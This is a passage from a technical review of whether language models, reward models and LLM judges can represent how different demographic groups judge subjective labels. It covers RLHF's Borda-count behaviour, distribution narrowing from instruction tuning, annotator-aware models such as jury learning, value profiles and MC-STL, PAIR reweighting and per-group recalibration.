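The first term on each right-hand side measures disagreement among the annotators, which the model can't change. The second measures the gap between the prediction and the pooled judgement, and is zero only when f equals p. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the squared-error result for any influence on people's ratings that isn't in the model's input.

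Real training only approximates this ideal. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) notes that log loss encourages a well-calibrated estimate of the distribution when training passes over the data at most once.

Both losses give every annotator the same weight, so a group with 15% of the annotators has 15% of the influence. These losses describe only models trained on annotators' labels, and an LLM judge may never have seen the labels that researchers compare it with. It learned from web text and from other annotators, and the equations don't show how close the average of those writers and annotators is to the average in POPQUORN or DICES-350.

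### Preference training and the Borda count

Many chat models also learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score u that predicts these choices:

$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\bigl(u(a)-u(b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Further training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

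Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's income. They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the alternatives. If p(a,c) is the share who prefer a to c, the best-fitting scores satisfy the following equation for every answer a (leaving out a small penalty on large scores):

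$$\sum_{c \ne a} \sigma\bigl(u(a)-u(c)\bigr) = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c)$$

The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the answer that wins more comparisons overall must have the higher score.

In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank three colours from most to least preferred. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green.

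| | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people put blue first. Without green, which is nobody's favourite, blue would beat red by three to two.

Preference training can therefore go against the majority. With only two answers, though, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, which ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit by reading about it and the other 20% gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses by 80 to 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues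 prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that the Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise from one prompt to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts from theory that preference training will both frustrate large groups and erase rare preferences.

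Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on real data. Some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless one, but the training data didn't record which criterion each annotator had used. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules, a reward model trained on both sets of choices scored the unsafe answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices. The hidden context here was the annotators' instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on minority groups.

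### From a narrow majority to a single answer

Even a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly can produce a one-sided language model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where 51% of people prefer one of two answers. That answer has a slightly higher reward, so a model that only maximises reward will give it every time.

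To limit such effects, RLHF normally adds a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. Let s be the share of people who prefer the first answer and q the reference model's probability of giving it rather than the second. If the rewards reflect s exactly, the trained model's probability π satisfies

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{q}{1-q}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

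The table gives π when 60% of people prefer the first answer.

| Reference model's probability | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

When the penalty for departing from the reference model is weak (small β), the model exaggerates the majority's share. A strong penalty preserves the reference model's preference, even if most people disagree with it. In this table, the model matches the split among people only when the reference model is neutral and β is 1.

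Xiao and colleagues found that two small models often started with probabilities near 0 or 1 when comparing two whole responses. They suspect that differences in length cause this, because a longer text usually has a much lower probability. One-letter ratings don't differ in length, so their starting probabilities may be less extreme.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide more direct evidence that instruction tuning narrows a model's answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, they asked models to choose at random according to stated probabilities, such as 70% A and 30% B. They repeated each request 200 times and measured how far the answers were from the target, using the same distance as Baan and colleagues (0 is a perfect match). The table gives averages over five targets.

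| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Another model, OLMo 2, has a public version from each stage of training. Its distance from the target rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after preference training, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Further training on material without instructions, mainly code, didn't have this effect on Qwen. Jang and colleagues also applied increasing fractions of the changes that tuning makes to a base model's weights, and the error grew with the fraction. These results are strong evidence that instruction tuning causes the narrowing. RLHF can't be the only reason, because Mistral's tuning reportedly didn't include it. One exception was Llama, which matched the 70/30 target better after tuning,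 with its distance falling from 0.15 to 0.02.

The answer that gains probability isn't necessarily the majority's. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that instruction tuning made number choices less varied in every pair of models it measured. But different models settled on different numbers, and the base versions' choices didn't predict which. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning steadily concentrates the probabilities of the first token. Occhipinti and colleagues read their models' ratings from that token.

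Narrowing a distribution hides differences between groups that lean the same way and exaggerates differences between groups that lean opposite ways, so the result can't show how people are split. In the middle row of the table for RLHF, a β of 0.1 turns 60% into 98%. It would turn 80% into almost exactly 100%, so a 20-point gap between two groups would shrink to less than 2 points. But rates of 45% and 55% would become 12% and 88%, widening a 10-point gap to 76 points.

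A model that leans toward the majority may still have information about how people's answers split. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as 100 different people, and its answers were on average 0.46 away from the real distribution. When they asked it for the distribution directly, the distance fell to 0.22. This fits the earlier finding that asking a model for a percentage works better than asking it to answer as a group member.

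Training on questions with one right answer may make models lean further toward the majority. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of annotators would choose a label. On the most disputed texts, reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family beat ordinary chat models built on the same base models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. However, most of these reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had not gone through its reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Ni and colleagues also found that larger models improved more consistently at predicting the majority label than at predicting how annotators split.

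Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction tuning also made models worse at adapting to examples of a particular person's answers. Accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and rose in 7. They suggest that tuning may create expectations that examples can't easily override, or may rely too much on tasks with a single correct answer, but they leave these explanations to future work.

### Averaging several judges

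If each model settles on its own answer, combining several models might restore some of the variety among people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether combining LLM judges brings their ratings closer to human ratings. Three people and five LLM judges rated 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation was 0.356 between two LLM judges and 0.357 between two people, but only 0.207 between an LLM judge and a person. A panel of LLM judges can therefore disagree about as much as a panel of people and still give ratings quite different from theirs.

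For a fair comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person's ratings aside and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two people. The table shows their results converted to correlations. The two "unlimited" columns are estimates that apply the usual formula for averages to the paper's correlations between pairs of raters.

| | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person | Unlimited people |
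|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of judges could match one person on the first two, which they class as subjective. This depends on their assumption that each extra judge adds about 60% of the previous one's improvement. Under the usual formula, the gains shrink more slowly, and by that estimate about eight similar judges would match one person on hallucinations. But a large panel of people would do far better than a large panel of judges on all three. Averaging removes the judges' individual quirks but keeps the tendencies they share, which only partly match those that people share.

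Making the ratings more varied doesn't solve this either. On a second dataset, about health advice, fine-tuning three models raised the spread of their ratings from 32% to 107% of the human spread, but their correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. Neither dataset was used to compare demographic groups, so these results are about people in general.

### Annotators who disagree with the aggregate

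One study seems to contradict the idea that models favour the majority. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) compared six LLMs with 11 annotators who had labelled emotions or moral values in online comments. To find how each model would label the comments without information about any annotator, the researchers gave it examples with random labels. They then repeated the test with one annotator's real labels or the aggregate labels.

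The models matched the aggregate labels worse than they matched most individuals. When the examples included real labels, the aggregate ranked on average at the 22nd percentile. The models also tended to do better with annotators who agreed less with the aggregate. Of 24 correlations, covering both the models' accuracy and how much the real labels improved it, 17 fit this pattern. Six of those 17 were statistically significant, as was one in the opposite direction.

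Chochlakis and colleagues suggest that aggregation creates inconsistent labels, because different annotators win the vote on different texts. Another possible reason is that annotators could choose several labels per text. Voting removes labels that few people chose, so a model that assigns many labels might match an annotator who chose many better than it matches the aggregate. The evidence is limited, with at most 100 test texts per group of annotators and no correction for testing many correlations. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the relationship with agreement became mixed.

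More importantly, the "minority annotators" in this study are people whose labels differ from the aggregate, and the study doesn't consider their demographic groups. A model can give the minority label and still agree more with the majority group. In the first section's example, where 60% of all annotators call a comment offensive, a model that labels it "not offensive" matches 45% of group A, the majority group, and only 20% of group B.

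## Can a model be trained to predict each group's judgements?

A model that isn't told which group an annotator belongs to can't predict different judgements for different groups. Researchers have tried to fix this by training models on individual labels together with information about the person who gave each one. These models predict well for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, and fairly well for new annotators if they are given some of their past ratings. Knowing only a new annotator's demographics has helped very little, although studies have mostly tested this on predictions for individuals, where demographics matter least, rather than for groups.

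The answer depends heavily on what a study holds back from training. Some studies hold back texts and test whether the model can predict how annotators in the training data would judge new comments. Others hold back annotators, which is a harder test and a more relevant one for predicting what a group in general would say, because most members of any group are not in the training data.

### One output for each annotator

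The earliest of these designs predicted each annotator's labels separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three of 18 annotators had labelled each post as hate speech or not. The model turns a post into a list of 768 numbers and passes it to 18 small output layers, called heads, each trained to predict one annotator's labels. The heads share the part of the model that processes the text, so the other annotators' labels help the model predict those of someone who labelled few posts.

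A majority vote of the 18 heads predicted the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. Eighteen separate models scored only 53.5 and took seven times as long to train. The spread of the heads' predictions also tracked human disagreement better than ordinary confidence scores did. But a model that predicted the amount of disagreement directly from the text did about as well, so this benefit doesn't require separate heads.

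Heads need many labels per person. On GoEmotions, where 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit posts, the heads did better than the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion in the training data, so their heads had no positive examples of it. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four of the six, but scores varied so much between training runs that the two models' ranges largely overlapped.

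Averaging the predictions from the heads of a group's members would give a prediction for the group, but Davani and colleagues didn't test this. Their model also has no head for a new person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) models clusters of annotators who tend to agree, instead of individuals. It reports better results than either majority labels or individual models, while using fewer resources for training. A cluster's predictions could be used for a new person, but presumably only after that person had labelled enough texts to show which cluster they belong to.

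### Demographics as an input

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 used a dataset with far more annotators. It has 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Most of the 17,280 annotators rated only about 20 comments, too few to train a separate head for each annotator.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) borrows a design from film recommendation systems. Its model learns a list of numbers for each annotator and each demographic category. It predicts an annotator's rating of a comment from the annotator's list, the lists for their demographic categories and a representation of the comment. A user specifies a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals, and the model averages the predicted ratings of twelve matching annotators. It repeats this with many randomly drawn juries and reports the median result.

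Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, instead put a description of each annotator in front of the comment, giving their demographics and their answers to a survey about life online. Both models learned by minimising the squared error on individual ratings. The table shows how far, on average, the models' predictions were from individual ratings of new comments.

| What the model sees | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
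|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Comment and annotator ID | – | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and annotator ID | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | – | 0.69 |

In jury learning, less than a third of the total gain comes from knowing annotators' demographics, and the rest comes from knowing the individual annotator. The full model also narrowed the gap in error between groups. The comment-only model was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.87 for white annotators, while the full model was off by 0.65 and 0.60. On 550 comments rated by ten people each, the full model's prediction of the average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the comment-only model.

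These results all concern annotators whose other ratings were in the training data. For a new person, the model can use only their demographics, and Gordon and colleagues didn't report how well that works.

Fleisig and colleagues wanted to predict whether a comment offends the people it targets. One model predicts which group a comment is about, and another then predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to that group. The error in predicting those annotators' average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. This comes closer to testing group judgements than the other early results do, but each comment had only five annotators, and the average covers only those who belonged to the group.

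The model may also have recognised individuals from their descriptions, since more than 91% of the combinations of demographics and survey answers belonged to only one annotator. Annotator IDs didn't help the model, but Fleisig and colleagues suspect that this is because it makes poor use of arbitrary numbers.

One result is harder to explain as the model recognising individual annotators. A model given only an annotator's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as a model given all the demographics. By the paper's figures, a typical annotator shared that combination with several hundred others. But some of the differences between these models may be due to chance. Adding only gender raised the error from 0.88 to 1.0, even though the model could have ignored it.

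### When a profile works as a name tag

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise individual annotators. They trained Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including both POPQUORN tasks and DICES-350. A line before each text gave the annotator's ID number, their demographics (race, age, gender and education), both or neither. The training target was that annotator's rating. The prompt never included past ratings, so the model could learn an annotator's habits only by seeing their ID or profile with their ratings during training.

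For annotators seen in training, demographics slightly improved predictions on new texts in all five tasks, and annotator IDs improved them much more. Adding demographics to the IDs did not help further. IDs also brought the models' predicted distributions closer to the real ones on the texts that people disagreed about most. For annotators held back from training, neither demographics nor IDs improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. This is unavoidable for IDs, because the training data contains nothing about a new annotator's ID. The result for demographics suggests that the model had learned almost nothing general about how groups judge texts.

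To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues split the known annotators by how common their profiles were. Nearly all the gain from demographics came from people whose combination of race, age, gender and education was unique in the test set, and there was no consistent gain for people with common profiles. The model had used profiles such as "Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree" to identify individual annotators.

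This is strong evidence against using demographics to predict new individuals' ratings, but weaker evidence about group averages. Orlikowski and colleagues didn't compare predicted and actual averages for each group, and, as with prompting, a better estimate of a group's average barely improves scores for individuals. The samples were also small. Of POPQUORN's roughly 33 Black annotators for offensiveness, about 23 would have been in the training data and seven in the test data. A model can't learn much from 23 people about how Black annotators in general differ from others.

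### Past ratings and written summaries

A model can adapt to new people if its input includes their past ratings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared four inputs: no information about the rater, demographics, examples of the rater's past ratings, and a "value profile", which is a short description that another language model writes after reading those examples. One DICES rater's profile included a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity.

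For each input, they trained Gemma 2 9B to predict the same person's ratings of other texts. Half of the raters were kept out of training, so every test was on new people. The gain from an input is the drop in log loss compared with having no information about the rater:

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f(y \mid x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f(y \mid x, \text{information about the rater})\bigr]$$

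Here f is the probability the model gave to the actual rating y. If that probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

Past ratings helped significantly on all four large datasets. Value profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of that gain, and a person can read and correct their own profile more easily than a list of ratings. The quality of the model that writes the profiles matters, since profiles by two smaller models didn't help on DICES. Demographics made little difference except on a political opinion survey, where party and ideology predict many answers.

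One of the datasets Sorensen and colleagues used was a sample of the toxicity ratings from the two earlier studies. Those studies, by Gordon and colleagues and Fleisig and colleagues, both found that demographics cut the error by 0.09 points for known annotators. Sorensen and colleagues found hardly any benefit for new annotators. They used only 864 raters and reduced the ratings to two labels, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports the view that part of the earlier gains came from recognizing individual annotators.

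They also sorted raters into a few clusters, each with a single profile. The method starts with 100 candidate profiles and searches for the small set that best predicts everyone's ratings when each rater is matched to the profile that fits them best. A new rater joins the cluster that best predicts the ratings they have already given. On DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the gain from past ratings. The two clusters differed mainly in how sensitive their raters were to toxic language in general.

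In the four-cluster version on DICES, every cluster had almost the same demographic mix, which limits what can be learned from the clusters about group deviations. Suppose strict annotators call 50% of replies unsafe and lenient annotators call 20% unsafe. If half of the Black annotators and half of the white annotators are strict, the clusters predict a rate of 35% for both groups, even if the groups object to different replies. On the political survey, by contrast, one cluster was almost entirely conservative and another mostly liberal.

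One could use value profiles to predict a group's judgement of a new text by collecting past ratings from a sample of its members, predicting each member's rating of the text and averaging the predictions. Sorensen and colleagues didn't test this method. They report that the models' probabilities were well calibrated when all raters were pooled, and leave the question of who is represented poorly to future work.

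### Value groups in MC-STL

Parappan and Henao trained a model for groups directly, with calibration in each group as an explicit goal. Their method is called MC-STL, short for MultiCalibrated Subjective Task Learning. It assigns every label to one or more "value groups", which researchers can form in three ways:

- They can cluster the reasons given for the labels. A standard algorithm (K-means) groups reasons with similar meanings, GPT-4o summarises each cluster, and a psychologist chooses the largest number of clusters that still have clearly different summaries. On a set of moral judgements about duties, this gave three groups, centred on care, on protection from harm, and on dignity and autonomy.
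- They can use an existing list of values, such as the ten in Schwartz's theory of basic human values. GPT-4o-mini assigned labels to these values, and psychologists approved 95% of a sample of 3,000 assignments.
- They can use annotators' characteristics, as with the 14 DICES-990 groups, which come from gender, country, ethnicity, age and education.

The model learns a list of numbers $v_k$ for each group k. For a text x and a label that belongs to the set of groups S, it adds the average of those lists to the representation of the text, $e(x)$:

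$$f(x, S) = e(x) + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} v_k$$

A small network turns the result into a score h. For a yes-or-no label, the predicted probability is $\sigma(h+b)$, where σ is the same S-shaped function as in preference training and b is a constant. For ordered labels such as safe, unsure and unsafe, the model uses the same score with a different constant for each cut-off.

On DICES-990, a young Black woman in the United States with a college degree belongs to five groups, and the model makes the same prediction for everyone in the same five groups. It can therefore make predictions for a new person whose groups are all on its list, but not for a new group. For example, the only genders on the DICES-990 list are men and women, so the model can't represent a non-binary annotator's gender.

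### Does matching a group's average make a model multicalibrated?

For yes-or-no labels, MC-STL minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{labels}} \text{log loss} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_k \alpha_k\, n_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{y}_k \,\|\, q_k) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_k \lVert v_k \rVert^2$$

The middle part, the group-level term, compares the share of "yes" labels in group k, $\bar{y}_k$, with a summary of the model's predictions for that group, $q_k$, and is zero when the two match. The number of labels in the group is $n_k$, and $\alpha_k$ gives more weight to groups whose mix of labels is unusual. The last part keeps the group lists small, and the two λs set the balance between the parts.

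The paper describes $q_k$ as an average predicted probability. Matching averages would be a much weaker requirement than multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right at every score. In the earlier example with 100 comments, group B called 16% of one half offensive and 84% of the other half, so its average was 50%. A model that predicted 84% for the first half and 16% for the second would match that average but be 68 points off on every comment.

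The published formula converts each prediction to almost exactly 1 if it is above $\bar{y}_k$ and almost exactly 0 if it is below, so $q_k$ is the share of predictions above the group's rate, not the average prediction. Suppose a group's true rate is 50% on half of the texts and 10% on the other half, so $\bar{y}_k$ is 30%. A perfect model would predict 0.5 and 0.1, and the term would penalise it because half of its predictions, rather than 30%, are above 0.3. The term would not penalise a model that predicts 0.9 for a random 30% of the texts and 0.2 for the rest.

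Two other problems weaken the term. The conversion is so abrupt that it provides almost no training signal for predictions more than about 0.001 away from the group's rate. And in the example with 100 comments, group B would have a weight $\alpha_k$ of zero because its overall rate matches everyone's, even though it disagrees with the others on every comment.

The log loss is a more plausible source of calibration, because it rewards predicting the true rate and MC-STL is given the group. The version of MC-STL for preferences between two answers supports this explanation, because it was well calibrated without a group-level term. It has only a learned constant for each group that makes predictions more or less confident.

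However, the term seems to have helped in an experiment on DICES-990. Removing it, by setting all the $\alpha_k$ to zero, lowered the average calibration slope from 1.02 to 0.82 (ideally 1) and raised the average bias from 0.02 to 0.08 (ideally 0). The formula doesn't explain why the term would help, and only repeated training runs could show whether the difference is more than chance.

### Results by dataset

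Parappan and Henao's test, which fits a line to each group's ten bins, is closer to multicalibration than their loss is, but the line can have a slope of 1 and a bias of 0 even if the bins alternate between too high and too low. The table compares MC-STL with the competing method that predicted labels best on each dataset. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" label a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" label, so guessing gets 0.5. For HH-RLHF, the figures are the accuracy at predicting which of two answers people preferred.

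| Dataset | Groups | AUC, majority labels | AUC, best competitor | AUC, MC-STL | Slope and bias, best competitor | Slope and bias, MC-STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValuePrism, duties | 3, from reasons | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.02, −0.02 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| ValuePrism, rights | 4, from reasons | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81, 0.06 | 0.96, 0.00 |
| ValuePrism, Schwartz | 10 values | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.77, 0.13 | 0.98, 0.02 |
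| HH-RLHF | 7 values | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.96, 0.02 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| DICES-990 | 14, from annotators | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.07, −0.01 | 1.02, 0.02 |
| DIVE | 10, from annotators | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.78, 0.04 | 1.06, 0.00 |

Only the experiments on DICES-990 and DIVE (safety ratings of AI-generated images) test whether a model can predict the judgements of groups of annotators. The HH-RLHF values describe the pair of answers, so a model could in principle infer them from the text. ValuePrism, the set of moral judgements, doesn't identify any annotators. Sorensen and colleagues also used ValuePrism, and treated each value, right or duty as if it were a person.

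On DICES-990, most of the gain over majority labels came from simply telling the model which group the annotators belonged to. The best competing method, adapted from Fleisig and colleagues, does this in words and was already well calibrated on average. MC-STL was slightly better, and its AUC varied less across the 14 groups, with a standard deviation below 0.005. When Parappan and Henao assigned labels to groups at random, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.68, which shows that the real groups carried information.

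They also included a model with one head per annotator, which reached an AUC of 0.70 on DICES-990. The comparison is unfair to this older design because they averaged all the heads into one prediction for everyone. Predicting each group's judgements from its own members' heads would have been a better test.

The DICES-990 test used new conversations but the same annotators as training. If a group includes a few unusually strict people, the model learns their strictness in training and scores better on the test as a result. The results therefore show how well the model is calibrated to these particular Black annotators, for instance, but not how well that calibration would carry over to other Black annotators. The groups also don't include intersections, such as Black women, so the model could be miscalibrated for those without affecting the reported figures.

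Parappan and Henao cite a drop in disagreement as further evidence for their groups. Splitting the DICES-990 annotators by gender removed 2% of the disagreement about a text, and splitting them by all five characteristics removed 51%. But five characteristics allow 120 combinations, and each conversation has only about 60 to 70 ratings. Many combinations would contain only one person and therefore no disagreement, so overall disagreement would fall sharply even if the characteristics were unrelated to people's judgements.

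### When the group comes from the annotator's reason

The versions of MC-STL based on reasons identify the group at test time. The model takes the reason an annotator gave for their label, finds the cluster with the most similar reasons, and uses that cluster to predict the label.

One item in ValuePrism is about waking up your boyfriend if he sleeps too long. A judgement based on care supports waking him, and one based on dignity and autonomy opposes it. An explanation that people should decide for themselves when to get up nearly reveals the judgement. Part of the AUC of 0.78 on duties therefore comes from explanations, which exist only after someone has made the judgement. A moderation system judging a new post has no such explanation, and a user who could supply one could just as easily supply the label.

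The model can still answer a conditional question: how would someone judge this if autonomy mattered most to them? Parappan and Henao suggest letting users choose their values, or showing a range of answers under different values. Predicting a group of people would take one more step. For a group g and a text x,

$$\Pr(\text{support} \mid x, g) = \sum_k \Pr(k \mid x, g)\,\Pr(\text{support} \mid x, k)$$

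This assumes that people who reason from the same value judge the text alike, whichever group they belong to. MC-STL supplies only the last factor, which is how people who reason from a given value judge the text. Suppose it predicts 80% support for an action among people who reason from care and 20% among those who reason from autonomy. If 70% of a group reasons from care and the rest from autonomy, 62% of the group will support the action, compared with 38% if only 30% reasons from care. Someone would have to find out that share for each group, and it may change from one text to the next.

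### PAIR: copying labels to match a population

A simpler method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its training data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, borrowed it from survey research. If a group makes up a share $P_s$ of the population and $S_s$ of the annotators, each of its labels gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

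Suppose the population is half type A and half type B, but each text has six labels from A and three from B. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR copies each of B's labels once, giving each text six labels from each type.

Eckman and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on 3,000 real tweets. They took the share of people who had called each tweet offensive, lowered it by up to 30 percentage points for type A and raised it by the same amount for type B. They then drew simulated labels, trained a classifier and measured how far its predictions were from the original shares. With too few labels from B, the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Copying labels from B kept the error close to that of a model trained on a representative pool. F1 scores hardly changed with or without copying,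 so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

PAIR didn't help with hate speech, which was much rarer in the data. The simulation may be part of the reason. If nobody originally called a tweet hateful and the shift is 20 points, A's rate stays at 0% because it can't go lower, while B's rises to 20%. A representative pool then averages 10%, further from the original 0% than the unbalanced pool's 6.7%. This can't happen on tweets that had split people roughly in half, and on those tweets PAIR showed signs of working for hate speech too.

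These tests measure only the aggregate. Annotators' characteristics determine the weights but aren't part of the model's input, so the model makes the same prediction for every group. The table shows how copying changes the prediction for a tweet that 30% of group A and 70% of group B call offensive, if the model learns the average of its training labels exactly.

| | Prediction | Error for the population (points) | Error for A (points) | Error for B (points) |
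|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six labels from A, three from B | 43.3% | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| After copying B's labels | 50% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Separate prediction for each group | 30% and 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying removes the error for the population, but it reduces B's error by only a quarter and increases A's by half. If the annotators already match the population, every weight is 1 and PAIR changes nothing. The error of 42.5 points in the earlier example, for a group that makes up 15% of the population, would remain.

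Copying labels also adds no new opinions. If only three people represent a group, doubling their labels doubles the influence of their personal quirks. The weights help only if they are based on characteristics that affect people's judgements, which was true by design in the simulation.

A model that predicts each group's judgements separately can do the same job as PAIR after training. It weights the predictions by each group's share of the population, so switching to a different population means changing the weights, not retraining. If the model predicts 30% for group A and 70% for group B, its prediction for a population that is 80% A and 20% B is 38%. This works only if the separate predictions are right, and checking them requires labels from members of each group who weren't in the training data.

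## How can a few human labels correct a model's outputs for each group?

Labels from a group's own members can also correct a model's outputs without retraining it. They can improve the probability for each text, or the average over a collection, such as the share of last month's comments that the group would call offensive. A platform deciding what to do with one comment needs a good probability for that comment, while a social scientist comparing how groups see a forum may need only the averages. Averages are much easier to correct. About a hundred labels from a group can remove most of a large error in its average, but they give little information about which texts the group sees differently.

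### Recalibrating scores for each group

Recalibration uses texts with both model scores and human labels to learn a rule for correcting the scores. To recalibrate by group, one fits a separate rule to each group's labels, and users then have to specify whose judgement they want.

Suppose a model gives every comment one of five scores. Each score has 300 judgements from group A and 100 from group B. The model is perfectly calibrated for the two groups pooled together, but B objects more often than A at four of the five scores.

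| Model's score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A saying "offensive" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Share of B saying "offensive" | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Score for B, temperature scaling | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Score for B, temperature and offset | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
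| Score for B, isotonic regression | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

For a yes-or-no label, temperature scaling divides the log odds of a score p by a constant T. A common extension, Platt scaling, also adds an offset b:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

Without the offset, the rule can only move all scores towards 0.5 or all of them away from it. B's scores mostly need to rise, so the best temperature (about 1.3) improves the low scores and makes the high ones worse. The average score stays at 0.50, although B's rate is 0.63, and adding an offset corrects this.

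Isotonic regression assumes no formula and requires only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected score. It starts with B's observed rates and merges neighbouring scores wherever the rate falls as the score rises. B called 60 of 100 comments offensive at a score of 0.30 and 50 of 100 at 0.50, so both scores are corrected to 110 ÷ 200 = 0.55.

Because isotonic regression follows the observed rates closely, it needs more labels than a rule with one or two constants. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight-line correction with a small neural network. With 100 labelled examples, the two had about the same average error per item. With 1,500, the network's average error was 0.32 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 for the straight line. But the judge was simulated, with a curved distortion that no straight line could fit, and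 the reference scores came from GPT-4 instead of people. The experiment therefore shows that flexible corrections need more data, but not how many labels a real group would require.

### What recalibration can't add

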